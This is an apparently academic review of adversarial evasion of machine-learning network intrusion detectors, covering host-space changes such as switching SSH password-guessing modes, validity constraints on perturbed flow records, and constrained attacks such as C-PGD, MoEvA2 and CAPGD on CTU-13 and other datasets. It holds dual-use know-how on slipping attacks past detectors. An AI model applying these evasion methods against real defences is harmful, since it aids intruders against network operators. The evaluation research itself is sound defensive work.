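Verkerken and colleagues checked whether anyone had tested detectors by changing what the attacker's machine does. They gathered 316 papers from three earlier reviews and from the citation links of three well-known studies. A keyword search narrowed these to 201 that appeared to deal with adversarial attacks, and two researchers examined them by hand to see where each study made its changes.

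Nearly all of the papers edited existing data, either as features or as packets. None had the attacker carry out the same attack with different commands. A 2024 paper by Catillo and colleagues came closest by delaying traffic through the network settings of the attacker's machine. This method requires administrator rights and slows the machine's legitimate traffic. Only 12 of the 201 papers collected any data from a real network.

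### One setting and many features

The team's main experiment used password guessing against an SSH server. The same attack program can either make several guesses over one TCP connection until the server closes it, by default after six failures, or open a new connection for every guess. Changing one character of the command switches between the two modes.

They trained five kinds of model on one variant and tested them on the other. For the benchmark tests, they used corrected versions of CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. These datasets contain only the first variant, so they produced the second with a network simulator. They also recorded both variants on a home network with more than 35 active devices. On the variant used for training, the models detected at least 99.3% of the malicious records and raised almost no false alarms. The table gives the share of records the models detected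 from the other variant.

| Model | CICIDS2017, trained on this attack | CICIDS2017, trained on all attacks | 2018 dataset | Home network, trained on several guesses per connection | Home network, trained on one guess per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 49.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 98.6% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
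| Support vector machine | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 49.0% | 100% |
| Neural network | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In 17 of the 25 cases, the model missed almost everything. Training on more kinds of attack did not help, and it ruined the performance of the one model that had done well on CICIDS2017. The two perfect scores in the last column show that the outcome also depends on which variant the model learned first.

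Differences in the flow records explain the failures. Between the two variants, the client's packet count differed by 60%, the server's by 155%, the number of packets with an ACK flag by 111% and the flow duration by 416%. Dozens of other features also changed, by different amounts. The team had expected several features to change but could not predict which ones or by how much. In a two-dimensional plot of the records, the variants formed separate clusters.

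Sending six times as many guesses took fewer than six times as many packets. Every SSH connection starts with a TCP handshake, an exchange of software versions and an agreement on encryption keys, whether one guess follows or six. This fixed overhead probably accounts for much of the difference.

Having more control over the machine did not reliably make an attack more successful. Altering the network's delay, loss and error rates, which takes administrator rights, defeated only one of the ten benchmark models, and so did replacing the operating system. The other models still detected at least 73% of the records. Two different password-guessing programs, which need no special rights, fooled most of the models.

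### A valid imitation that misled

Verkerken and colleagues tested whether edited records could replace real traffic. They took real records of the variant with one guess per connection and multiplied the packet and byte counts by six, which was the simplest reasonable estimate. For the reverse conversion, they divided the counts by six. They then updated every dependent feature so that the records still satisfied the domain constraints, and tested the edited records on the models trained on real records of the variant being imitated.

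All five models detected the real traffic almost perfectly, so they should also have detected the edited records if those resembled it. The support vector machine and the neural network did, but the decision tree, the random forest and gradient boosting detected none of them. A researcher relying on the edited records would have wrongly reported that these three models could not detect the attack.

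Checking the constraints could not have prevented this. Multiplying the packet and byte counts by the same number leaves the mean packet size unchanged, so the three features remain consistent. The records were valid but did not describe the traffic that the attack produces. Researchers can therefore reject every impossible record and still draw the wrong conclusion about a detector.

One weakness of the test is that the factor of six was a crude guess. The team knew the true differences by then but chose not to use them, because anyone who has measured them already has the real traffic and doesn't need to imitate it. That is a fair point about practice, but trying one estimate for one attack doesn't establish their broader view that reproducing such changes in the feature space is almost impossible. They also consider it infeasible to turn one variant into the other by editing captured packets,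 which would mean deleting and inventing whole connections, but they did not try it.

### Limits and objections

Most of the evidence comes from password-guessing attacks, and all of it comes from detectors that read flow records. Verkerken and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say their review may have missed relevant papers. In an appendix, they test other attacks. None of the five models detected any variants of a denial-of-service attack, but the models still caught between 57% and 71% of the records from altered port scans. Another setting of the password-guessing program had no effect on the traffic.

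They also answer several objections, including that an attacker can edit captured packets and resend them. They agree, and count this as a host-space perturbation if the attacker has the necessary rights, but insist that the test use what the router records afterwards, not the edited file.

A second objection is that these are not adversarial perturbations, because the features change so much. They reply that the term has widened over the years and that the change the attacker makes directly is tiny. The objection still has some force, because PGD looks for a misclassified input close to a familiar one, whereas these models failed on traffic unlike anything in their training data. Retraining on examples of the new variant raised detection above 99.9%, as one would expect if the main problem was missing data.

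The researchers say their approach doesn't assume an unusually powerful attacker, because it requires no more knowledge or access than the original attack did. They argue that anyone who edits collected data should explain how an attacker could produce the same changes, not that gradient-guided evasion is impossible. Their suggestions for future work include the hardest form of the inverse problem, which is to work out what action on the sender's machine would produce a small change that a gradient attack finds in a flow record.

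## How often perturbed records break the rules

The records that Verkerken and colleagues edited gave misleading results even though they obeyed every rule. Many published attacks produce records that break rules anyone could check, and some researchers still don't check them. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), for example, applies five attacks to UNSW-NB15 without enforcing any rules, and acknowledges that this may produce records that no real flow could have. Other teams have measured the share of invalid records. Most of their figures for PGD are above 60%, but they aren't directly comparable because each team used different rules.

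### Learning rules from data

In a 2021 paper, Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules from data instead of writing them by hand. They used an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984, which starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that any real record contradicts. The algorithm needs no examples of impossible records, which traffic datasets don't supply.

Their illustration has two features, the protocol (TCP or UDP) and the service (SSH, DNS or NTP). Each candidate rule says that the protocol has a certain value *or* the service belongs to a certain set. With two protocols and six possible sets of one or two services, there are 12 candidates. Four kinds of record are enough to delete ten of them:

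| Record | Candidate rules it deletes |
|---|---|
| TCP, SSH | "UDP, or service in S", for S = {DNS}, {NTP} and {DNS, NTP} |
| TCP, DNS | The same form, for S = {SSH} and {SSH, NTP} |
| UDP, DNS | "TCP, or service in S", for S = {SSH}, {NTP} and {SSH, NTP} |
| UDP, NTP | The same form, for S = {DNS} and {SSH, DNS} |

Two rules survive:

(protocol = UDP or service ∈ {SSH, DNS}) and (protocol = TCP or service ∈ {DNS, NTP})

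A TCP record must therefore use SSH or DNS, and a UDP record must use DNS or NTP. The algorithm infers that SSH over UDP is invalid without being given an example of it.

However, if the dataset contained no DNS over TCP, the learner would also keep the rule "UDP, or service in {SSH}", which would reject legal DNS records sent over TCP.

### Permissive rules for eleven features

The learned rules are stricter when each candidate may list more values per feature. Sheatsley and colleagues show this with two features of four values each, where four of the 16 possible records appear in the data. If the candidates list three values per feature, the surviving rules accept only those four records, so the algorithm has just memorised the data. With two values per feature the rules accept five records, and with one value they accept seven.

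The team used one value per feature in its experiments to give the attacker as much freedom as the method allows. With this setting, the method cannot learn the protocol-service rule above, because the four records would eliminate all six candidates of that form. This did not affect the results, because neither protocol nor service was among the features tested.

The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the team cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which lowered the detector's accuracy from 77% to 70%. The remaining features were the connection flag, the bytes sent in each direction, a marker for packets with identical source and destination, a count of compromised conditions, and six rates describing errors and related connections. The OPTICS clustering algorithm grouped numerical values into ranges that could be treated like categories. The team kept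 5,330 of roughly 10,000 candidate rules. Each rule lists one value or range for every feature, and a record breaks the rule only if it differs on all 11.

Some of what the algorithm learned matches expert knowledge. It learned, for example, that a record must show zero bytes sent if the receiving machine rejects the TCP connection, and that packets with the same source and destination never get a reply. But it also learned that connections with handshake errors towards a particular service are spread over many destinations. TCP doesn't require this pattern, which appeared almost exclusively in the dataset's probing attacks.

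### Repairing records with a solver

When a perturbed record broke a rule, the team tried to project it onto the constraints using DPLL, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of logical rules. DPLL picks a value for one unassigned feature, works out which other values that choice forces, and then moves on to the next feature. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries another value.

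The solver could change only the 20% of features whose current values satisfied the fewest rules, which is at most two out of 11. Letting it change more features would make a valid record easier to find, but would also undo more of the perturbation that had fooled the model. If the solver found no valid record within this limit, the team counted the attack as a failure and the record as correctly classified.

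In preliminary experiments, the team enforced the rules after every step of the attack, but this sometimes confined the search to small, isolated regions of valid records around the original. They therefore let the attack run unconstrained and repaired its output afterwards.

### PGD against a one-feature attack

The detector was a small neural network with two hidden layers. Each PGD step moved every numerical feature by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so 35 steps could move a feature by about a third of its range. Categorical features could only switch completely from one value to another, so no record could be 95% TCP. The violations the team counted therefore came from combinations of values, not from fractional categories.

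The team repeated the experiment on a second dataset of 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing pages, with features such as URL length. On both datasets, at least 60% of PGD's outputs were invalid after more than ten steps. The highest rate was 82%.

The comparison attack, called Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), changes one feature at a time. For each feature i, it calculates how quickly the score of the target class t rises (J_ti) and how quickly the other classes' scores rise in total (O_i). The feature's importance is:

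S_i = J_ti · |O_i| if J_ti and O_i have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise

CSP moves the feature with the largest |S_i| by a fixed amount in the direction of S_i's sign, then recalculates. After ten steps, at most 10% of its outputs were invalid, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. The solver repaired almost all of CSP's invalid outputs but failed on about 40% of PGD's phishing examples.

The form of the learned rules favours CSP. A record satisfies a rule if it matches the rule's list on at least one feature, and the original record does so for every rule. CSP keeps most of these matches because it leaves most features unchanged, while PGD can lose all of them because it changes every feature. CSP would have less of an advantage with arithmetic rules, which a single changed feature can break.

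The paper's most quoted robustness result is that enforcing the constraints restored 34 percentage points of accuracy, but this figure comes from phishing data, not a traffic detector. More PGD steps normally make an attack stronger, but on NSL-KDD they moved records further from satisfying the constraints and left more records that the solver could not repair. These records were counted as correct, so the detector's measured accuracy rose.

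### Filtering NSL-KDD records

Grini and colleagues kept NSL-KDD's categories and discarded invalid records, attempting no repair except rounding. They ran seven attacks, including PGD, against a neural network with three hidden layers, starting only from malicious records. Up to 80.3% of the outputs were invalid. PGD, FGSM and the repeated form of FGSM did poorly because they tend to change every feature. JSMA, an older attack that changes only a few features and is one of the two methods CSP combines, seemed the most practical.

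Removing the invalid records reduced the attacks' "severity" by between 52.49% and 99.84% in most cases. Severity is the paper's score for how much an attack harms a classifier, although the paper gives no formula for it. A second experiment tested whether records made to fool the original network also fooled other models:

| Target model | PGD, all outputs | PGD, valid outputs | JSMA, all outputs | JSMA, valid outputs |
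|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.80 | 1.70 | 36.32 | 25.55 |
| Decision tree | 37.96 | 2.35 | 36.99 | 23.29 |
| Random forest | 48.03 | 4.27 | 41.61 | 4.27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 38.42 | 0.85 | 35.39 | 44.13 |
| Convolutional network | 54.38 | 0.16 | 23.83 | 9.98 |

After filtering, PGD goes from being the stronger attack to being much the weaker one on nearly every model. Its remaining score may not reflect successful attacks. Against the random forest, four attacks all score exactly 4.27 after filtering, which could happen if the remaining errors were on records that the forest misclassified even without an attack.

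When the team attacked a convolutional network directly, PGD produced no valid adversarial examples, and neither did either form of FGSM or DeepFool, another gradient attack. PGD also had no valid successes on CTU-13 in separate experiments. Grini and colleagues take the convolutional network result as a sign that more complex models are more robust. It could equally mean that the network's gradients led these attacks towards invalid records. An attack designed to stay within the rules might still find valid records that fool the same network.

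As printed, the filter also has no branch for UDP or ICMP, so it would discard every such record, including ones that no attack had touched. The treatment of fractions is unclear as well. According to the text, binary features are rounded to the nearest whole number, but the printed algorithm "casts" them to integers, which in most programming languages drops the fraction. If an attack lowered a TCP column from 1 to 0.95, rounding would restore it to 1, but casting would usually make it 0, and the filter would then reject the record. Both problems could raise the invalid rate, while the lack of any check on sums and averages lowers it.

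The paper concludes both that domain constraints make models more robust by shrinking the space of possible adversarial examples and that restricting examples to valid ranges often amplifies their impact. These claims conflict, and the reported results mostly support the first. In the second experiment, severity rose in only one of the 42 combinations of attack and target model (JSMA against nearest neighbours).

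### Eight checks on flow records

A newer experiment, reported in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) by Espindola, Santin and colleagues, focuses on the arithmetic rules that Grini's team left out. They used 4,937 records of denial-of-service attacks to attack a neural network trained on UNSW-NB15. The network took 49 numerical features as input, 24 describing timing and 25 describing volume, and detected 4,788 of the records before any perturbation.

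The team wrote eight checks:

- **Equal totals (three checks).** The extractor records the byte total twice under different names, for the whole flow and for each direction. The two values must agree.
- **Spread (one check).** The variance of the packet sizes must equal the square of their standard deviation.
- **Ordering (three checks).** The mean packet size must lie between the smallest and the largest, for the whole flow and for each direction.
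- **Missing replies (one check).** If no packets came back, 13 features that describe the return traffic must all be zero.

Every original record passed all the checks that applied to it, within a small tolerance for numerical error, so any violation counted came from the attack. The largest perturbation budget was 0.1 on features scaled from 0 to 1. PGD took 30 steps without a random start, and this version of FGSM searched for the smallest change that worked.

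| Features attacked | Method | Detected records that evaded | Evading records that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.5% | 2.0% |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 56.3% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 98.7% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.4% | 99.97% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 98.5% |
| Both | PGD | 80.9% | 99.8% |

When PGD changed volume features, 3,895 records evaded the detector, but only one of them passed every check. One reason is that the variance must equal the square of the standard deviation. If an attack adds 0.01 to the scaled value of each, that relationship holds only by coincidence.

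The low violation rates for timing are weak evidence that the perturbed timing values are valid, because only the check for missing replies involves timing features. All the violations in the timing-only attacks came from records in which nothing was sent back but the perturbed features described the timing of replies. Other timing changes passed because no rule tested them. For example, the list doesn't require the mean gap between packets to lie between the shortest and the longest, or the gaps to fit within the flow's duration.

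Espindola and colleagues also measured how much each attack changed the correlations between features, which some researchers use as a sign of realism. At the largest budget, PGD changed the correlations by an average of 0.063 when it perturbed only volume features and 0.267 when it perturbed all features. The volume attack did not reverse the sign of any of the 219 strong correlations in the original data. Yet almost every successful record from both attacks broke a rule. Correlations describe a whole set of records, so they can look nearly normal even when the values within each record are inconsistent.

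When FGSM attacked all the features, increasing the budget beyond 0.05 reduced its success rate and moved the correlations further from their original values.

### Packets changed before extraction

To test whether the checks would also reject unusual but genuine flow records, the team changed packet timing, packet length or both in the packet data, then extracted the features again. Every resulting record passed the checks. None of the strong correlations changed sign, and the average change in correlation at the highest setting was between 0.016 and 0.034.

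This is partly true by construction, because an extractor that computes two byte totals from the same packets could hardly make them disagree. It is still a useful control because it shows that records can pass the checks after large changes to the traffic, and fail only when someone edits the numbers separately. The team did not compare evasion rates between the two routes. Changing a packet's timestamp can also change which flow the packet belongs to, so they could not match each new record to its original.

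### Corrected CICIDS2017 records

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* applies similar checks to corrected CICIDS2017 records. The attacks could change 42 of the 82 features, but not flags, protocol fields or the victim's replies. After each perturbation, the experiment clipped values to the training range, rounded whole-number features, and put every minimum, mean and maximum back in order. It then checked eight of the extractor's formulas, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. All the clean records satisfied them.

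Even after this tidying, an average of 74% to 93% of the altered records broke each formula, so the share that broke at least one must be at least as high. Small budgets hardly helped, because the rate was already 74% to 81% at the smallest budget, which typically changed a feature by about 18%.

These figures include records made by blending two real attacks instead of following a gradient. Blending can break a formula as easily as PGD can. For example, the midpoint between two possible flows, one with 10 packets averaging 600 bytes and the other with 60 packets averaging 100 bytes, has 35 packets, 6,000 bytes and a mean of 350 bytes. That record is impossible, because 6,000 bytes divided among 35 packets gives a mean of about 171.

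When the attacks were repeated, recomputing all eight formulas after every step made little difference to their success. Under the strongest attack at the largest budget, a convolutional network detected 18.7% of the malicious records without the recomputation and 20.7% with it. The other models' detection rates changed by about one percentage point or less, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

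That result goes against the large drops that Sheatsley's and Grini's teams reported. One likely reason is that eight formulas leave most of the features free, so the attack can still succeed by changing those and recalculating the dependent columns. A high invalid rate evidently doesn't prove that a detector would withstand the same attack once someone corrected the attack's arithmetic.

### Distorted traffic classes

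A perturbed record can also satisfy every formula yet no longer describe an attack. Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, suggest that many reported misclassifications may come from this kind of distortion rather than a real weakness in the detector. Suppose a perturbation lowers a flood's packet rate until it matches ordinary web browsing. The record might still be consistent, but traffic at that rate would not overwhelm its target. A detector that classified the record as benign would arguably be right, but the experiment would count an error because the record still has its original label.

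A small perturbation budget does not guarantee that a traffic record keeps its correct label, and this affects what robust accuracy measures. The class-specific ranges that Sheatsley and colleagues used are one attempt to address this. Espindola's eight checks do not address it, even though all the records in that experiment were denial-of-service attacks, which often rely on traffic volume to work.

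Catillo and colleagues call their explanation an intuition and their results an initial warning. They tested two popular attacks on normal and denial-of-service traffic, which is too little to show how much of the literature the problem affects. They still advise "extreme caution" about lessons on robustness and adversarial training drawn from such attacks. Their follow-up, *Similarity Is Not Enough* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2026), examines perturbed records whose features contradict one another.

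### Why the rates cannot be compared

| Study | Data | Rules | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheatsley and colleagues | NSL-KDD, 11 features; phishing pages | 5,330 and 1,995 learned rules | PGD: at least 60% after more than ten steps, up to 82% |
| Grini and colleagues | NSL-KDD | Binary columns; TCP services and flags | Up to 80.3% across seven attacks |
| Espindola and colleagues | UNSW-NB15, denial of service | Eight checks on sizes and missing replies | PGD: 36% for timing, 96% for volume or both |
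| *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* | Corrected CICIDS2017 | Eight extractor formulas | 74–93%, averaged over formulas |

The 80.3% and the 82% in this table are close only by chance, because the two teams tested different things. They don't establish that about four in five perturbed records are invalid. Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, lists four ways a record can fail: a value out of range, a binary feature that is neither 0 nor 1, a wrong category membership, or a broken semantic relation between features. Grini's filter mostly covers the second and third, along with the relation between protocol, service and flag. Sheatsley's attack prevented fractional categories from the start, so the team counted only broken relations. Espindola's features include no categories. The rules behind the 80.3% and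 those behind the 96% do not overlap.

The percentages also have different denominators. Espindola and colleagues report violations as a share of the records that the detector originally caught, and separately as a share of the successful evasions. For PGD on timing features, the figures are 36% and 56%. Perturbation budgets differ too. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* uses a logarithmic scale, where a limit of 0.1 allows quite different changes to the same flow than it would on a min-max scale.

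Learned rules can also be wrong and reject records that are possible. Sheatsley and colleagues learned 5,874 rules from NSL-KDD's training records alone and applied them to the test records. The rules rejected 401 of these, or 1.7%, although all of them came from the dataset itself. On the phishing data the rate was 0.45%. The team reasonably takes this as evidence that the rules generalise well to new data, but error rates on ordinary records can't be assumed to apply to perturbed ones. PGD moves records into regions where the dataset has few examples, so the algorithm has had little chance to delete mistaken rules there. Among the perturbed records that the rules reject, the share that are possible could be much higher than 1.7%, and nobody has measured it.

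An attack's measured success rate also depends on how invalid records are handled. A filter discards them, while a projection tries to repair them, so the same attack looks weaker under a filter if invalid records count as failures. Suppose 80 of 100 perturbed records are invalid and 15 of the remaining 20 fool the detector. The success rate is 15% if the invalid records count as failures and 75% if they are excluded. If a projection then repairs half of the 80 and 10 of those still fool the detector, the first figure rises to 25%. All three figures are correct, but a paper that reports only one of them leaves out how many records were invalid and how they were handled.

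The age of the data affects some rules more than others. The variance is always the square of the standard deviation, but lists of services and protocols go out of date. Many web pages now travel over QUIC, a UDP-based protocol that did not exist when the traffic in NSL-KDD was simulated in 1998, so rules learned from that dataset could reject this traffic as impossible. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that if a growing share of normal traffic breaks the learned rules, a network operator can take it as a sign that the traffic has changed and the rules need updating.

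## Adding the rules to what the attack optimises

Most of the studies in the last section ran an image attack first, then discarded or repaired records that broke the rules. Thibault Simonetto and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg instead made the rules part of the search, so their attacks look for a record that both fools the model and obeys the rules. In a series of papers, they tested these attacks on botnet traffic from CTU-13 and on datasets of loans, phishing pages and hospital records.

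### A language for rules

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* starts with a small formal language for writing a dataset's rules. The user supplies only the rules, and the attacks stay the same across datasets. An expression can contain constants, features, the features' original values and the four arithmetic operations. A rule either compares two expressions (with <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >) or requires a feature to take a value from a list. "And" and "or" join rules into longer ones.

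Most of the rules described earlier can be written in this language. The link between packet size and bytes becomes "mean × packets = bytes". Rules can also refer to the original values, as in "packets ≥ original packets" for a sender who can add traffic but not remove any. An implication is written as an "or", so "a UDP flow has no SYN packets" becomes "the UDP column is 0, or the SYN count is 0". The grammar doesn't quite cover even the paper's own data, because the rule that links a loan's monthly payment to its interest rate uses an exponent, which the printed grammar lacks.

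### From rules to penalties

Each rule then becomes a *penalty function*, which is zero when a record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. The table applies the paper's conversions to the record PGD made from the running example. That record has 15 packets, 1,000 bytes, a mean of 675 bytes, a largest packet of 1,500 bytes, 1.5 SYN packets and a duration of zero.

| Rule | Penalty | Value for the perturbed record |
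|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | Largest packet ≤ bytes: 1,500 − 1,000 = 500 |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is a tiny positive number | 0 < duration: τ |
| a = b | Absolute value of a − b | Mean × packets = bytes: 15 × 675 − 1,000 = 9,125 |
| a is in a list | Distance from a to the nearest value in the list | SYN count in {0, 1, 2, …}: 0.5 |
| A and B | Penalty of A plus penalty of B | Largest packet ≤ bytes, and mean × packets = bytes: 9,625 |
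| A or B | The smaller of the two penalties | UDP column = 0, or SYN count = 0: 0.05 |

A penalty measures how far a record is from obeying the rule, so it shows whether the attack's last step brought the record closer, whereas a filter only accepts or rejects the record.

*Constrained PGD* (C-PGD) subtracts the penalties from the loss. With ω_i for the i-th rule, it tries to solve:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − Σ_i penalty(x + δ, ω_i) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

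Each step follows the gradient of this whole expression, not just of the loss. In this example, raising the perturbed record's byte count would reduce the penalty for "largest packet ≤ bytes", but it would also reduce the loss. The sign step raises the byte count if the penalty term has the steeper slope and lowers it if the loss does.

The formula contains no weights, so the balance between the loss and the penalty depends on the units. A violation of 9,125 bytes would far outweigh a loss of 2 or 3. Dividing by the byte column's range of 100,000 reduces the same violation to about 0.09, and the loss could then far outweigh the penalty.

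### Why a product rule goes to repair

The penalty for "mean × packets = bytes" has a gradient almost everywhere, but C-PGD doesn't use it because the penalty is not *convex*. A convex function's value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points, so a downhill search on it can't get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest.

The two flows blended in the last section show that the product rule fails this test. Both satisfy the rule, so their penalty is zero, but the record halfway between them has a penalty of 35 × 350 − 6,000 = 6,250. Lists of allowed values also fail, since SYN counts of 1 and 2 have no penalty but 1.5 does. Linear rules, such as "largest packet ≤ bytes", always pass.

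C-PGD therefore puts only the convex penalties into its gradient. For the other rules, a *repair function* R overwrites features directly:

x^(t+1) = Π(R(x^t + α · sign(g)))

Here g is the gradient of the loss minus the gradients of the convex penalties, and Π is the norm projection. R restores the product rule by recalculating one column from the others, for example by raising the bytes to 10,125 or lowering the mean to 66.7.

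The norm projection comes last in this formula, so it can undo the repair. A mean of 66.7 bytes is far outside the ball set by the earlier l_∞ budget of 0.05, and the projection would move it back to 525 bytes. Fifteen packets of that average size total 7,875 bytes, not 1,000. Repairing last would satisfy the rule, but the record might then exceed the budget.

### Searching without a gradient

The second attack in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* is MoEvA2, which the later papers call MOEVA. It uses the same penalties but no gradient. For every candidate record, it computes the probability the model gives to the malicious class, the distance from the original and the total penalty. The attack succeeds when the probability is below the detection threshold, the distance is within the budget and the penalty is exactly zero.

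MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many generations. The population begins as identical copies of the original record, which already obeys every rule. Random starting records did worse in preliminary experiments. In each generation, the algorithm makes new candidates by combining feature values from two existing ones, then randomly changes some non-fixed features within their allowed ranges. When it selects survivors, it favours candidates that no other candidate *dominates*. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one.

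Suppose two candidates are equally far from the original. One breaks no rules, but the model gives it a malicious probability of 0.8. The other has a probability of 0.3 but a penalty of 500 for breaking rules. Neither dominates the other, so both can survive, and a later combination of the two may be valid and undetected. C-PGD instead adds its objectives into one total and follows a single record.

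MoEvA2 needs the model's output probability but not its parameters, so it can also attack random forests, whose output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

### Botnet traffic and loans

For the traffic test, the team used the 756-feature version of CTU-13 that Chernikova and Oprea had built for FENCE. They held 324 features fixed and wrote 360 rules linking features, 326 of them linear. The attacks started from 389 botnet records that a small neural network had detected. Their l_2 budget was 4, compared with a maximum possible distance of about 27.5 between two scaled records. The credit data had 47 features, 19 of them fixed, and ten linking rules, seven of them nonlinear. The attacks on it started from 4,000 loans and had a budget of 0.2.

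The table gives the percentage of original records for which each attack produced a record that fooled the network, one that obeyed the rules within the budget, or one that did both.

| Attack | CTU-13: fooled | CTU-13: obeyed | CTU-13: both | Credit: fooled | Credit: obeyed | Credit: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 | 0 | 0 | 22.20 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, then a solver | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.43 | 0 |
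| C-PGD | 17.57 | 0 | 0 | 22.03 | 61.68 | 9.85 |
| MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.90 | 100 | 97.48 |

Plain PGD fooled the traffic model every time but never produced a valid record. The solver, a commercial optimisation program called Gurobi, then searched for a valid record close to each PGD output. It always found one, but the model correctly classified every one of them as botnet traffic. Sheatsley and colleagues, who used a solver with learned rules, had encountered a milder form of the same problem.

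C-PGD did worse on the traffic data than either of these. The penalties reduced the share of records that fooled the model from 100% to 17.57%, yet none of the outputs satisfied all the rules. The paper attributes this to the number of rules, because each rule adds a term to the objective and the gradients of these terms often point in different or even opposite directions.

For example, suppose that partway through an attack a record has a smallest packet of 700 bytes, a mean of 650 and a largest packet of 600. The rule "smallest ≤ mean" has a penalty of 50, which a higher mean would reduce. The rule "mean ≤ largest" also has a penalty of 50, which a lower mean would reduce. The gradients of the two penalties with respect to the mean cancel out, so the attack changes the mean as if neither rule existed.

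C-PGD produced no successful valid attacks on CTU-13, whether it ran for 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps. MoEvA2's success rate rose with longer runs, from 12.92% after 100 generations to 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. Stopping the search at 100 generations would have made the detector look fairly robust.

C-PGD had limited success on the credit data, which has only ten linking rules. It obeyed the rules for 61.68% of the loans and fooled the model for 22.03%. It did both for 9.85%, less than the 13.6% or so expected if the two outcomes were unrelated. Obeying the rules and fooling the model seem to have conflicted even with so few rules.

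The attack's success depends on the model as well as the rules. Against a random forest trained on the same CTU-13 features, MoEvA2 succeeded only 5.41% of the time. The forest may really be more robust, or its output, which changes in jumps, may give the search too little guidance.

The 100% success rate refers to records that satisfy the 360 rules, which makes them valid in the terms used here. The paper calls them "feasible", but it assumes that the attacker can edit features directly, and the team built no traffic from them, so nobody knows how many are realizable.

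### Rules that a defender adds

The same paper turns the difficulty of satisfying rules into a defence. For a pair of important features, the defender adds a column that is 1 if exactly one of the two is at or above its average in the training data, and 0 otherwise. A new rule requires this column to match the features it came from. The column jumps between 0 and 1, so a gradient doesn't help satisfy the rule. The defender then retrains the model with the extra columns, which the attacker knows about. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 100% to 0% on the CTU-13 model and from 97.48% to 80.43% on the credit model.

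This defence probably does less against someone who sends real traffic. The feature extractor would compute the new columns, so every record would automatically obey the new rules. A retrained model might still be harder to fool for other reasons, but the credit results suggest this effect was small, since MoEvA2 still fooled the retrained credit network on 93.33% of loans when the rules were ignored. Most of the reduction in the attack's success came from the difficulty of fooling the model and satisfying the rules at the same time.

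### A better gradient attack

C-PGD's failure could have come from its particular design rather than from its use of gradients. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues tested this by building a stronger version, *constrained adaptive PGD* (CAPGD).

C-PGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule. CAPGD checks at intervals whether the objective is still rising and halves the step size if it isn't, an idea taken from the AutoAttack versions of PGD. It also uses momentum, so each move is three quarters the new step and one quarter the previous move. After every norm projection, it repairs the record by recalculating any feature that a rule sets equal to an expression of other features. It runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point in the ball, in case the first run gets trapped among invalid records.

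The original C-PGD formula already includes a repair in every step, but the later paper presents the repair as new.

The team tested five neural network designs for tabular data on four datasets, with an l_2 budget of 0.5 throughout. They attacked only the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as botnet traffic or phishing pages, and counted invalid outputs as failed attacks. Robust accuracy on CTU-13 is therefore the share of botnet records the model still detects.

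CAPGD worked well on three of the datasets. Robust accuracy on phishing pages fell from over 92% to between 10.9% and 72.6%, depending on the model. On credit data it fell from 66–70% to between 0.2% and 55.5%, and on hospital records from 72–80% to between 10.2% and 65.1%. C-PGD never lowered robust accuracy by more than five percentage points.

That comparison may be unfair to C-PGD. Both attacks took ten steps. In a run that short, C-PGD's schedule as printed starts with a step of a tenth of the budget and makes each later step a tenth the size of the previous one. If the step size is the distance moved, the whole run covers only about 11% of the budget, not counting any movement caused by repairs.

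Simonetto and colleagues also removed the new parts one at a time. The adaptive step size usually mattered most on the phishing and hospital data. Removing it raised robust accuracy on one hospital model from 10.2% to 42.3%. Repairing at every step made a clear difference only on the credit data, where most of the linking rules are nonlinear. This fits the repair function's purpose, since the gradient can handle linear rules without it.

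On CTU-13, all five models detected the same number of botnet records under CAPGD as with no attack.

### Gradient first, then search

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed. Because CAPGD takes only a few seconds and succeeds on the easy records, CAA was up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone. It was slightly slower on CTU-13, where CAPGD had no successes. The two attacks also find different weaknesses. In a comparison that included a third attack, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 of the original records, and only MoEvA2 succeeded on another 953.

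The table gives the percentage of CTU-13 botnet records that each model still detected.

| Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA, 100 generations | CAA, 200 generations | CAA, 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

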